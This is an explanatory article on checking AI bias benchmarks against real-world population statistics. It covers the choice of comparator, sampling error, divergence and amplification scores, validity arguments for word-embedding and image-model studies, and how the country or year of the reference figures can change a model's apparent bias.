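# Checking AI bias tests against real-world population statistics when the statistics differ in place, date and definition

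## What is a model's output compared with?

A bias test for an AI model, also called a social-bias benchmark, uses a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule to measure how the model treats or depicts social groups. In many of these tests, the tester has a model invent a doctor or a chief executive many times, then compares the share who are women with an official statistic on real doctors or chief executives. Statistical offices rarely compile their figures for this purpose, so the available figure may describe another country, an earlier year or a different set of people, or may itself be an estimate. Any of these problems can change how biased the model looks.

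Even when the statistics match in place, date and definition, the size of a measured bias depends on what the model's output is compared with. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six language models, 30 times each, to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of US chief executive jobs, so the models produce well over twice the real share. The excess is much smaller when compared with the US population, which is 49.8% women. Parity, meaning equal shares for every category, gives a benchmark of 50%. A tester could also make no comparison, since an invented CEO has no true gender for the model to get wrong.

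The 180 characters can't show which of these is right. The three numbers agree on direction in this case because the models produced so many women. If a model had made 40% of its CEOs women, it would be 7 points above the workforce figure and 10 points below parity, so two testers with identical data could report opposite biases.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between a reference figure, a comparator and a target. A reference figure is a published or calculated statistic about real people that someone compares with a model's output. A comparator is any distribution the output is measured against, whether or not anyone claims the output should match it. A target is a comparator that someone has adopted as the standard the output should meet for a stated use. The 33.0% is a reference figure, and it serves as a comparator once a tester subtracts it from 77%. It becomes a target only when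 someone gives a reason why fictional CEOs should mirror the current workforce, for instance because the user wants to simulate that workforce. Parity is also a comparator, though it describes no actual population. Which comparator should be the standard is a separate dispute that better statistics do not resolve.

### From prompt to score

Only some bias tests need population figures. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tests for prompted models into four families: demographic representation (who appears in the output), stereotypical association (which traits or jobs go with which group), counterfactual fairness (whether the answer changes when the tester swaps the group in the prompt) and performance disparities (whether the model does its task worse for some groups). Population figures matter for demographic representation, and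 for stereotypical association when the trait is a job. A counterfactual test doesn't need them because it compares the model's answers with each other.

The comparison begins with a prompt that specifies a role and a place and leaves the other details to the model. In the plainer of Zheng and colleagues' character prompts, the model must create one person who holds a given job in a given country and supply a name, a setting, a motivation, family or community ties and some biographical detail in a paragraph of under 170 words. The prompt does not mention gender. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead asked four models for a "profile" of a worker in each of 41 US occupations and had them fill in a form with seven fields, including gender and ethnicity.

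The wording of a prompt can change a model's output a lot. When Zheng and colleagues gave one model matched prompts in English and Chinese, women made up 68.4% of the characters in the English outputs and 43.2% in the Chinese outputs. Because the share depends on both the model and the prompt, it is risky to quote it as a fixed trait of the model.

Next the tester repeats the prompt, since one CEO says nothing about a share. Van der Linden and colleagues sent each request in a fresh context, so that the model could not see its earlier answers and balance them out. The number of repeats sets the sampling error, which is roughly

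standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

for a share p among n outputs. With 23 women among 30 characters (77%), that comes to 7.7 percentage points. A 95% interval by Wilson's method, which behaves better than the simple formula in small samples, runs from 59% to 88%. For a model that produced 30 women out of 30 the simple formula gives an error of zero, which is plainly wrong; Wilson's interval runs from 89% to 100%. Both intervals lie above all three comparators, so chance does not explain the lean toward women. With 10,000 outputs per occupation, the number van der Linden and colleagues collected from three of their four models, the standard error at 77% shrinks to 0.4 points. Extra outputs do nothing, of course, about an error in the reference figure.

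The next step is to label each character's gender. Zheng and colleagues used another language model for this. It could record a gender only from explicit text about the main character, such as a pronoun or a word like "mother", and could not guess from a name or an occupation. One of the researchers checked it by labelling 432 outputs by hand. Measured against those labels, the model scored 0.905 on precision (the share of its labels that were right) and 0.945 on recall (the share of the right labels that it found). These scores are decent, but because only one person labelled the outputs, we can't tell whether two people would have agreed.

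Outputs without a usable label are excluded when the share is calculated, and sometimes this excludes nearly all outputs. When Zheng and colleagues did not ask for race, religion or sexual orientation in the prompt, the models seldom stated them. In the typical batch of 30 characters, none had a usable label for any of the three. The researchers could compare these attributes with population figures only by instructing the models to state them, and what a model writes under that instruction may differ from what it writes without it. Even with the instruction, some labels matched no official category. For Claude Sonnet 5, this was true of the race and ethnicity labels of 28.7% of characters.

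The remaining parts of the test are the share of labelled characters who belong to the group, a reference figure to compare it with, and a formula that turns the two into a score.

### Where the reference figures come from

Five kinds of source supply most of the figures, and they differ in how much counting lies behind the number.

| Kind of source | How the figure comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
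| Census | A government tries to count every resident | 51.0% of usual residents of England and Wales were female in 2021 |
| Labour-force survey | Interviewers ask a sample of households about work, and statisticians scale the answers up | 33.0% of US chief executives were women in 2025 |
| Administrative record | An agency keeps files for its own purposes and publishes totals | US Social Security statistics on first names |
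| Opinion survey | Researchers ask a sample of people what they think or believe | Americans' guesses at the share of women in an occupation |
| Modelled estimate | A statistical model supplies a number where direct counts are missing or thin | 49.8% of US residents were female in 2023, by United Nations estimates |

In the CEO example, the official workforce figure is a survey estimate and the official population figure is a modelled one, so neither is a head count. Bias tests can also use administrative records indirectly. Doan and colleagues list the Social Security name statistics among the data for their experiments on older language models, where a first name stands in for a gender. Opinion surveys differ from the other sources because they record beliefs, so a tester who uses one is checking whether the model's output resembles what people think, which may or may not be accurate.

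The 33.0% comes from a table that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes each year from its Current Population Survey. Each row gives the number of people employed in one occupation, in thousands, and the percentages who are women, White, Black or African American, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. The racial and ethnic percentages need not add up to 100, because a Hispanic worker may be of any race and the table leaves out some racial groups. The table also doesn't show how many chief executives are Black women or how many are non-binary, so Van der Linden and colleagues had to leave both out of their audit.

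The reference figure depends heavily on which occupation row the tester picks. A companion BLS table for 2025 lists 20.876 million people in "management occupations", of whom 8.735 million (41.8%) are women. Chief executives are one detailed occupation within that group, and 33.0% of them are women. A tester who matched "CEO" to the whole group would get a reference figure almost nine percentage points higher from the same survey in the same year.

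The official definition of a manager is also narrower than the everyday one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women* (2016), management occupations include only people whose primary responsibility is planning and directing, while supervisors who do much the same work as their staff are counted in their staff's occupation. The same release reports that women were 27.9% of chief executives in 2015, five points below the 2025 figure. The federal government shutdown prevented the survey from collecting data in October 2025, so that year's average covers eleven months, and BLS warns that it is not strictly comparable with other years.

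### Gaps and divergences

The simplest score is the percentage-point gap:

gap = output share − reference share

If 77% of the CEOs in a model's output are women, the gap from the workforce figure is +44 points. A plus sign means that the group appears more often in the output than in the reference, and a minus sign means that it appears less often. Van der Linden and colleagues report that White workers fell 31 points short of their BLS share and Black workers 9 points short, while Hispanic workers were 17 points over and Asian workers 12 points over. The gap is easy to read, and a reader who doubts the reference figure can redo the subtraction with another one.

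It becomes clumsy when an attribute has many categories. Religion in one country might need seven gaps, some positive and some negative. Jensen–Shannon divergence compresses the whole comparison into a single number between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no overlap. Write pᵢ for the output share of category i, rᵢ for its reference share, and mᵢ for the average of the two. Then

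JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ / mᵢ)

where a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its own sum. The formula measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them and averages the two distances. Take a model whose CEOs are all women and compare it with parity. The output is (1, 0), the comparator is (0.5, 0.5) and the midpoint is (0.75, 0.25). The output's half of the formula gives ½ × log₂(1/0.75), about 0.21. The comparator's half gives ½ × [0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25)], about 0.10. The total is 0.31.

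Both scores, worked out for the two ends of the CEO result, look like this:

| Comparator | Gap at 77% women | JSD at 77% | Gap at 100% women | JSD at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chief executives (33.0%) | +44.0 | 0.15 | +67.0 | 0.46 |
| US residents (49.8%) | +27.2 | 0.06 | +50.2 | 0.31 |
| Parity (50%) | +27.0 | 0.06 | +50.0 | 0.31 |

Divergence does not show the direction of a gap, so a model that made every CEO a man would also score 0.31 against parity. Nor is it proportional to the size of the gap, and a score as small as 0.06 here represents 27 percentage points. Chance also raises it above zero, since even a sample drawn from the comparator itself will not match it exactly. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect for a combined score over race and ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, with resident populations as the comparator. Simulated samples from the comparators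 scored about 0.03, while the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, so sampling noise accounts for very little of the difference between the models and the comparators.

### The image-search study and its regression

Much of this method goes back to a study of search engines. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared Google's pictures of workers with BLS figures. They downloaded the top 100 image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid three online workers to label every picture. More than half of the occupations then fell away. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines. "Hairdresser" returned pairs of people, and a labeller could not say which of them was the hairdresser without leaning on the very stereotype under study. "Firefighter" returned dark silhouettes. The 45 occupations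 that survived showed no significant difference from the full BLS list in their spread of women's shares. (The dates slipped a little when the work reached the public: University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the press release, pairs pictures from April 2015 searches with percentages from 2013.)

With many occupations at hand, an average gap can hide the pattern that matters most. Imagine a search engine that shows 94% women for a job where women hold 80% of the posts, and 6% for a job where they hold 20%. The two gaps cancel out and the average is zero, yet both jobs look more segregated than they are. The term for this is amplification: an output more skewed than the comparator, in the same direction. Kay and colleagues used regression to separate amplification from a general tilt toward one gender. Van der Linden and colleagues later adapted the approach to language models, in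 a form that one can write as

log-odds(output share) = α + β × [ log-odds(reference share) − log-odds(median reference share) ]

The log-odds of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each occupation is one point, and the analyst fits a line through the points. The intercept α gives the output share that the line predicts for an occupation with the median reference share, and the distance between those two shares is the general shift. The slope β measures exaggeration. At a slope of 1, the output follows the reference apart from any general shift. A slope above 1 means the output widens the differences between occupations, and a slope below 1 means it narrows them.

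The imaginary search engine has a slope of 2 and no shift at the median, assumed here to be 50%. A job with 80% women has odds of 4 to 1, which a slope of 2 squares to 16 to 1, or 94%. The same rule turns 20% into 6%. The size of the shift therefore depends on where it is measured, since this engine's shift is zero at 50% and 14 points at 20%. Van der Linden and colleagues measure theirs at the group's median share, where most of the occupations lie, and so avoid extrapolating to unusual ones.

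Kay and colleagues found a shift away from women. For an occupation with 50% women, their intercept was −0.26, which they translate as about 45% women in the pictures (95% interval 38.9% to 48.2%), though the exact conversion is 43.5%. Their evidence for exaggeration was weaker. A curve that bent toward the extremes fitted better than one that did not, with a p-value of 0.06. Later work tends to cite the exaggeration as established, which slightly overstates the original result. The evidence is stronger for language models. Van der Linden and colleagues found the same S-shaped exaggeration of gender in all four of their models, which tended to assign a single dominant gender to each occupation.

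Kay and colleagues called the BLS figures their "gold standard", meaning a standard for what the workforce looks like. They set out three models for what a search engine ought to show. The engine keeps or heightens the gender skew under the stereotype model, matches the workforce under the reality model, and moves toward equal numbers of men and women under the balanced model. For CEOs, the reality model would call for 33% women and the balanced model for 50%. Neither uses the resident population as such. Their 2015 study did not consider that comparator, which is central to the study by Zheng and colleagues.

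The choice matters somewhat in practice because pictures influence beliefs. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations, then two weeks later showed them doctored search results and asked again. On average, the doctored results accounted for about 7% of the new estimate, and most of the rest came from the person's earlier opinion. People also rated results more highly when the pictures fitted the stereotype, so an engine that balanced its results might seem worse to its users, at least at first. Kay and colleagues declined to choose among the three models. Van der Linden and colleagues, who scored all their language models against BLS data, call those data a descriptive baseline, not an ideal.

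## What does agreement with official figures prove about a bias test?

Kay and colleagues used official figures to judge a search engine, and van der Linden and colleagues used them to judge a set of language models. Both groups treated a gap between the output and the workforce as a fact about the system. Researchers also use such figures to judge the test itself. They reason that a sound test should pick up something real, so its scores should follow the actual shares of women and men from job to job. If a test rates "nurse" as strongly female and "carpenter" as strongly male, and the large majority of nurses are women and of carpenters are men, the test seems to work.

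A disagreement with official figures means different things depending on whether the figures are used to judge the model or to check the test. Suppose that women make up 40% of the plumbers in a model's output and 3% in the official figures. A tester who already trusts the test will conclude that the model departs from the workforce. A tester who is still checking the test may conclude that the prompts or the labels are faulty. Using one official figure for both purposes is circular, because only a model that matches the workforce could then show that the test is sound.

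### Word embeddings and labour data

The habit of checking bias scores against labour data goes back to word embeddings, a technique older than today's chatbots. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that keep similar company get similar vectors. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, scored occupation words by how much closer each one lay to eight female words, such as "she" and "sister", than to eight male ones:

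score = (mean similarity to female words − mean similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* appeared in *Science* in April 2017, with the word "necessarily" dropped from its earlier title. It measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Across 50 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in the 2015 US labour statistics. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that every point lies on a rising line. For 50 first names used by both men and women, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84, and the researchers suspected that the age of the census data had weakened it.

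Caliskan-Islam and colleagues originally reported the 0.90 correlation to show that an embedding absorbs facts along with prejudices, not to validate a bias test. They called the occupational associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts. They also had to adapt the statistics to their method. The embedding had no vectors for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped titles they could not reduce to one word. The final list includes "worker", "officer" and "specialist", which hardly name occupations.

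Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, wanted to use old texts to study old attitudes. Few surveys of those attitudes exist, so they first validated their embeddings against census and labour data. Their modern embedding, built from Google News, had an r² (squared correlation) of 0.499 with women's shares of occupations in 2015, which is a correlation of about 0.71. In embeddings for single decades from 1910 to 1990, r² fell as low as 0.123. For the association between occupations and Asian surnames, r² was 0.065, a correlation of about 0.25. That result was statistically significant by the usual threshold, even though it left over 90% of the variation unexplained.

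*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 from the same kind of check in Britain, which covered 62 occupations and used figures from the Office for National Statistics. The three results (0.90, 0.71 and 0.57) are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the studies used different texts, occupations and scoring formulas, and one used a different country. Any of these could account for the differences in correlation.

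### Thirteen image models

Image generators make the comparison more direct, because a tester can count the women in the pictures and compare that percentage with the official one. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, collected 50 pictures per occupation from each of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and paid three people to label each picture. The share of women in the pictures correlated with 2022 US labour data at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion.

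A larger comparison followed two years later in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025), which gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without mentioning gender. The prompts were split equally among stereotypically male professions, stereotypically female professions, and professions with no strong stereotype. Two models refused a total of ten requests, which left 965 images. A language model judged whether each image showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 sampled images. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the software that wrote the prompts and scored the images, and the paper argues that such tools are essential, so the numbers deserve close scrutiny, though this isn't a reason to dismiss them.

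Each model drew each profession only once, so the "share of men" for a profession is the share of the 13 models that drew a man, and it can change only in steps of about eight percentage points. Across professions, this pooled share had a correlation of 0.87 with US labour data. This correlation does not describe any single model, and the models differed a lot. Runway's Gen-4 drew men for 96% of the male-typed professions and 4% of the female-typed ones, while Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men for 64% and 38%.

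Contreras also reports the correlation within each group of professions, and it is much lower:

| Professions | Correlation with US labour data |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| Stereotypically male | 0.39 |
| Stereotypically female | 0.45 |
| No strong stereotype | 0.55 |

### Why the overall correlation is so high

Correlation depends on how much the points scatter around a trend relative to how far they spread along it. When a tester picks jobs from both extremes, the spread grows, so the same scatter lowers the correlation less. Contreras's professions are widely spread by design. Men hold 81% of the jobs in the average male-typed profession, 50% in the average neutral one and 17% in the average female-typed one. Differences between these three averages account for 81% of the variation in the US figures.

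Scoring well on such a list takes little information. A lookup table that gave every profession the average of its group (81%, 50% or 17% men) would have a correlation of 0.90 with the US figures, slightly higher than the image generators' overall 0.87. Yet it would give the same figure to a profession with 97% men and one with 52% if both were in the male-typed group. The generators' correlation is therefore little evidence that their images track the workforce in any more detail than the broad division into men's jobs, women's jobs and the rest.

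The within-group correlations test for that detail. If the trend and scatter were the same everywhere, the narrower spread within the groups would alone reduce the correlation from 0.87 to about 0.6. All three observed correlations are lower than that, but each is based on only 24 or 25 professions. The 95% interval for the 0.39 correlation runs from about zero to 0.68, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

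It is still fine to choose jobs at the extremes. A tester who wants to know whether a model exaggerates needs jobs with very different shares, and a regression slope is easier to estimate when the points are far apart. But it is a mistake to compare correlations between studies whose job lists have different spreads, or to quote a correlation as if it were a grade.

A high correlation can also coexist with large errors, because it ignores both the scale and the level of the output. In this made-up example, each of the three models has a perfect correlation of 1 with the official shares of women:

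| | Job A | Job B | Job C | Job D | Job E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official share | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Model that exaggerates | 2% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Model that flattens | 44% | 47% | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Model that tilts toward men | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Real generators behave much like the first of these. Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the official share of women in only 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in only 7, despite correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers. Someone who saw only the correlations might think both models reproduced the workforce rather well.

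A correlation can also miss a general shift toward men or women. In Contreras's data, men appeared in 93.0% of the models' images for male-typed professions, 68.3% for neutral ones and 22.5% for female-typed ones. These figures are higher than the corresponding US averages by roughly 12, 19 and 5 points. The paper describes the female-typed result as a shortage of men relative to the labour data, but its own averages show a slight excess. The pattern it treats as amplification at both ends is partly a general shift toward men, and the correlation of 0.87 could not distinguish between the two.

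### Which kind of validity is at stake

Social scientists have long had to check measurements of things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, which they call constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their methods to research on fairness in computing. Construct validity is the degree to which measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that measurements don't simply pass or fail, and they divide construct validity into seven aspects. The measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover the whole construct (content validity). They should agree with established measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not pick up something else (discriminant validity). They should predict related facts (predictive validity) and support interesting hypotheses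 about the construct (hypothesis validity). Finally, researchers should consider what happens when people act on the measurements (consequential validity).

Agreement with official figures doesn't show convergent validity, at least for a test that claims to measure bias in a model. Convergent validity requires a second measurement of the same construct, made with a method that researchers have already validated. A table of employment by occupation measures who holds which jobs and contains no information about any model. *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025), which applies the methods of psychological testing to chatbots, has a looser definition that accepts any other test "believed to measure the same construct", but an employment table doesn't meet that definition either.

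Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated their scoring on a second embedding, built with a different algorithm from a different body of text. The two sets of gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.88, which suggests that the result is stable. But both sets came from the same formula and word lists, so a fault in the formula or the lists would affect both sets. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly validated measures can give "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a US defendant is to reoffend. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests in place of crimes, and this agreement would hide how poorly arrests record who commits crimes.

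Official figures fit better under predictive validity, which concerns whether the measurements predict something related to the construct that did not go into the measurement. That something can be a cause of the construct as well as an effect. Suppose the construct is the gender that written English associates with a job. People write "she" about nurses partly because most nurses are women, so a sound measure of the association should follow employment to some extent, and a correlation is modest evidence in its favour. Suppose instead that the construct is a chatbot's unfair treatment of women. Nobody has a theory that this unfairness must increase in proportion to how rare women are in a job, so agreement with employment figures is not evidence that the test measures unfair treatment.

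Discriminant validity requires that scores for one construct correlate with another only as far as the two constructs are related. A very high correlation with official figures is therefore suspicious. If stereotypes involve more than employment, a stereotype test that matched the labour statistics perfectly would only be measuring employment.

Garg and colleagues have the most useful evidence here. For a list of occupations, they compared the embedding's scores with official gender shares and with online workers' ratings of how strongly each job is stereotypically male or female. The embedding fitted the ratings better (r² = 0.655) than the official shares (r² = 0.452). The researchers then used the official shares to predict both the embedding scores and the ratings, and the errors in the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.811. Where the embedding treated a job as more female than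 its official share predicted, the raters tended to do so too. The raters were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and may not represent the country. Still, this result is much closer to convergent evidence than any match with labour data, and it comes from the jobs where the embedding and the official figures disagree.

Garg and colleagues describe the match with census data as a "positive control", a check that a method detects something already known to be there. They add that even this control is limited, because census shares do not fully capture how people associate gender or ethnicity with jobs. This description seems about right. The check would catch a test of gender associations that rated carpenters as female and nurses as male, which would probably be broken, but passing the check rules out little else.

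### Do bias tests predict bias in realistic use?

People who run bias tests usually want to know how a model will behave in real work. To check this directly, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared a common kind of short test with longer tasks. They call the longer tasks RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

The researchers adapted the short test from BIG-bench, a widely used suite. It gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and measures the probabilities that the next word is male ("he", "his", "boy") or female. It covers 40 occupations, half with a male majority and half with a female majority. For the realistic tasks, the researchers asked the models to write three kinds of text about people in the same occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a short profile of an imaginary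 user of a product, and a paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 versions per task and occupation. The researchers classified each text by its pronouns, so a story with mostly male pronouns counted as male.

They then calculated three scores for both the short test and the long texts. *Neutrality* is the average gap between the male and female shares, regardless of which is larger; a job with 80% male texts scores 0.6. *Skew* keeps the sign of the gap, so male-leaning and female-leaning jobs cancel out. *Stereotype* is the share of texts that match the job's majority gender minus the share that go against it. If the short test is a good stand-in for real use, a model that ranks as less biased on it should also rank as less biased in its stories, profiles and lessons.

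The study included nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The last two did not offer the word probabilities that the short test needs, which left seven for the main comparison. These are the correlations between the models' rankings on the short test and on each realistic task:

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
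| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. For all three scores, the middle-sized Llama 2 ranked as the least biased of its family on the short test. It also ranked as least biased on the realistic tasks in three of nine cases, the number expected from choosing among the three models at random. Among all seven models, the one ranked least biased on the short test never ranked least biased on the realistic tasks.

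Seven models are too few to settle the question. A rank correlation among seven has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a moderate real relationship could easily go undetected. The complete failure to pick the best of the seven is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nine independent random guesses would all miss about a quarter of the time. The models are also several generations old. Lum and colleagues mainly conclude that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard tests as stand-ins for real-world bias. The table supports that conclusion but does not show that the tests are useless.

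Lum and colleagues review six earlier studies that compared measures taken close to a model's inner workings with the model's behaviour on later tasks. The studies largely found that these measures were of little help in judging that behaviour. One study examined the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced alongside the method that gave the 0.90. So one method's close match with labour data does not guarantee that a related test will predict the bias of software built on the same embeddings.

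The two kinds of evidence can disagree because a correlation with official figures compares occupations within one model or one pool of models, while a developer who wants the least biased model has to compare models with each other. The official share of female nurses is the same whichever model is tested. Even if the results for seven models each correlated at 0.9 with the labour statistics, a tester would not know which model writes the most gender-skewed bedtime stories.

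The realistic tasks did not predict each other well either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation between any two tasks was at most 0.18, so replacing the short test with bedtime stories would not give a general measure of bias. Lum and colleagues do not present their tasks as validated measures, and they did not test effects on readers. They advise that an English teacher worried about the gender balance of AI-written exercises test the model on those exercises.

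## How much do the country and the year of the figures matter?

A tester comparing a model's output with the workforce has to choose a country and a year. Most of the studies described so far used American figures. Contreras scored the same 965 images from 13 image generators against both US and global labour figures, which lets us see how the choice affects the scores.

| Professions | Men in the images | Men in US jobs | Men in global jobs | Excess over US | Excess over global |
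|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.06% | 84.52% | 11.94 points | 8.48 points |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.76% | 52.75% | 18.54 points | 15.55 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.03% | 19.74% | 5.47 points | 2.76 points |

The images are the same in both comparisons, so the whole change comes from the reference figures. Every excess shrinks by about three points but none disappears, so the generators draw too many men compared with either workforce. The size of the excess is less certain, since switching the reference figures halves it in the female-typed professions.

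The three-point difference between the US and the world is uncertain. Contreras had four language models look up the share of men in each profession, mainly in data from the US government and the International Labour Organization, and took the median of their answers. The answers for a single profession had an average standard deviation of 4.1 points for the US and 5.4 for the world. Averaging over 25 professions cancels much of this error if it is random, but not if the models all relied on the same poor sources. The prompts were also in English and used professions familiar in the West, which makes a global comparison somewhat awkward.

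### One model's change of sign

Contreras also gave each generator a combined score. It takes the distance between the model's share of men and 50%, expresses how much larger or smaller this is than the same distance in the labour data, and averages the result over the male-typed and female-typed professions. A positive score means that the model exaggerates the workforce's imbalance. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.60% against the US figures and −2.00% against the global ones, so it went from slightly exaggerating the imbalance to slightly reducing it. The group averages reproduce both scores:

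| | US figures | Global figures |
|---|---|---|
| Male-typed professions (88% men in the images) | 38 / 31.06, or +22.3% | 38 / 34.52, or +10.1% |
| Female-typed professions (24% men in the images) | 26 / 32.97, or −21.1% | 26 / 30.26, or −14.1% |
| Average | +0.6% | −2.0% |

The score of +0.6% is the average of two large errors in opposite directions, so it does not mean that the images closely match the US workforce. In both male-typed and female-typed professions, Imagen 4 Fast drew about seven percentage points more men than the US figures. This counts as exaggeration in the male-typed professions and as moderation in the female-typed ones, so the two cancel out.

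The change of sign means very little, because each group contains only 25 images. One more man among the male-typed images would have raised the US score by 6.4 points, more than twice the 2.6-point effect of switching to global figures. If each image counts as an independent draw, the standard error of the combined score is about 17 points. The 2.6-point difference is exact for these 50 images, but they are too few to show whether the model's long-run score is above or below zero.

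The other 12 generators kept the same sign. Runway's Gen-4 had the highest score and Amazon's Nova Canvas the lowest against both sets of figures. Only Alibaba's two models traded places, so a buyer's choice between them based on these scores would depend on the reference figures. Wan 2.2 Flash exaggerated more than Wan 2.2 Plus when measured against the US figures (7.79% versus 7.04%) and less when measured against the global ones (2.16% versus 3.80%).

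### Doctors in different countries

Averages over 25 professions don't show how much the gender balance of a single occupation can vary between countries. *Doctors by age, gender and category*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers its member countries, most of which are rich. In 2023 women made up over half of doctors in the average member country for the first time. They were more than 70% of doctors in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and around 25% in Japan and Korea.

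MSD's *Personal sanitario* (2026), a drug company's Spanish-language reprint of the OECD chart, gives exact percentages for some of these countries. The last column of this table shows how an imaginary model would score if women made up half of the doctors it produced:

| Country | Women among doctors | Latest data | Gap for a model with 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 73% | 2023 | −23 points |
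| Lithuania | 71% | 2023 | −21 points |
| Luxembourg | 36% | 2017 | +14 points |
| Korea | 26% | 2023 | +24 points |
| Japan | 24% | 2022 | +26 points |

The same model underrepresents women compared with the Estonian figure, overrepresents them compared with the Japanese figure, and almost exactly matches the OECD average. Better statistics would not resolve this, since all the figures may well be accurate.

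For this occupation, the country matters far more than a difference of a few years. The OECD's *Women make up most of the health sector workers* (2017) puts the average share of women at 29% in 1990, 38% in 2000 and 46% in 2015. That rise averages 0.7 points a year, and at that pace it would take about 70 years to cover the difference between Japan and Estonia. The OECD's previous edition gave almost the same range as the current one, from 25% or less in Japan and Korea to over 70% in the Baltic countries.

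### Prompts that name no country

Testers often leave the country out of the prompt. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images with four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by an occupation. They compared the share of women in the images with US labour statistics. Such prompts don't mention the United States, so testers need a reason from outside the prompt to use US figures.

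The users' location is one possible reason for choosing a country's figures. If an American company makes training brochures for American hospitals, US figures describe the workforce its readers will meet. A public chatbot has users in many countries, and averaging those countries' figures gives a poor answer. Suppose 60% of a service's users live in Estonia and 40% in Japan. The weighted share of women doctors is 53%, which is about 20 points below Estonia's share and 30 points above Japan's.

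Language is a weaker guide. A prompt in English does not show which country its writer has in mind, since people use English in many countries with different workforces. Global figures avoid favouring one country, but they describe a workforce that no user has seen, and they may include little data from poor countries with limited statistics.

Naming a country helps, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the phrase "in the United States" does not by itself determine which people the output should be compared with. They compare it with the country's residents, but present this choice as a premise that someone could reject. If a writer sets a story in one country for readers in another, the audience could matter more than the setting. Migration and the rules for who counts as a resident can also make a country's official population a poor proxy for the people who live there.

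A tester whose prompt names no country can still draw some conclusions. If only 5% of the model's doctors were women, that share would be far below Japan's, the lowest in the OECD chart, and the tester could report that the model showed too few women relative to every country in the chart. If 50% were women, the direction of the gap would depend on the country, and the tester could report only that the prompt was too vague for this comparison.

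### Hazelwood and the city of St. Louis

American courts have faced a similar problem. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a suburban school district in St. Louis County, Missouri, had discriminated against Black teachers. The relevant law had applied to public employers since March 1972. In the next two school years, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

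The two sides disagreed about where the district could have hired from. The government counted teachers in the county and the neighbouring city of St. Louis, and 15.4% of them were Black. Hazelwood wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff 50% Black. In the county alone, the share was 5.7%.

The Court measured each shortfall in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how much a result typically differs from its expected value by chance. For n hires and a Black share of p in the comparison area, the expected number of Black hires is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)).

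| Comparison area | Black share of teachers | Expected among 405 hires | Actual | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County and city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County alone | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

Under the Court's rule of thumb, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on whether hiring was random with respect to race. Both rows use the same hiring record, but the result is far above that threshold with the government's area and below it with Hazelwood's.

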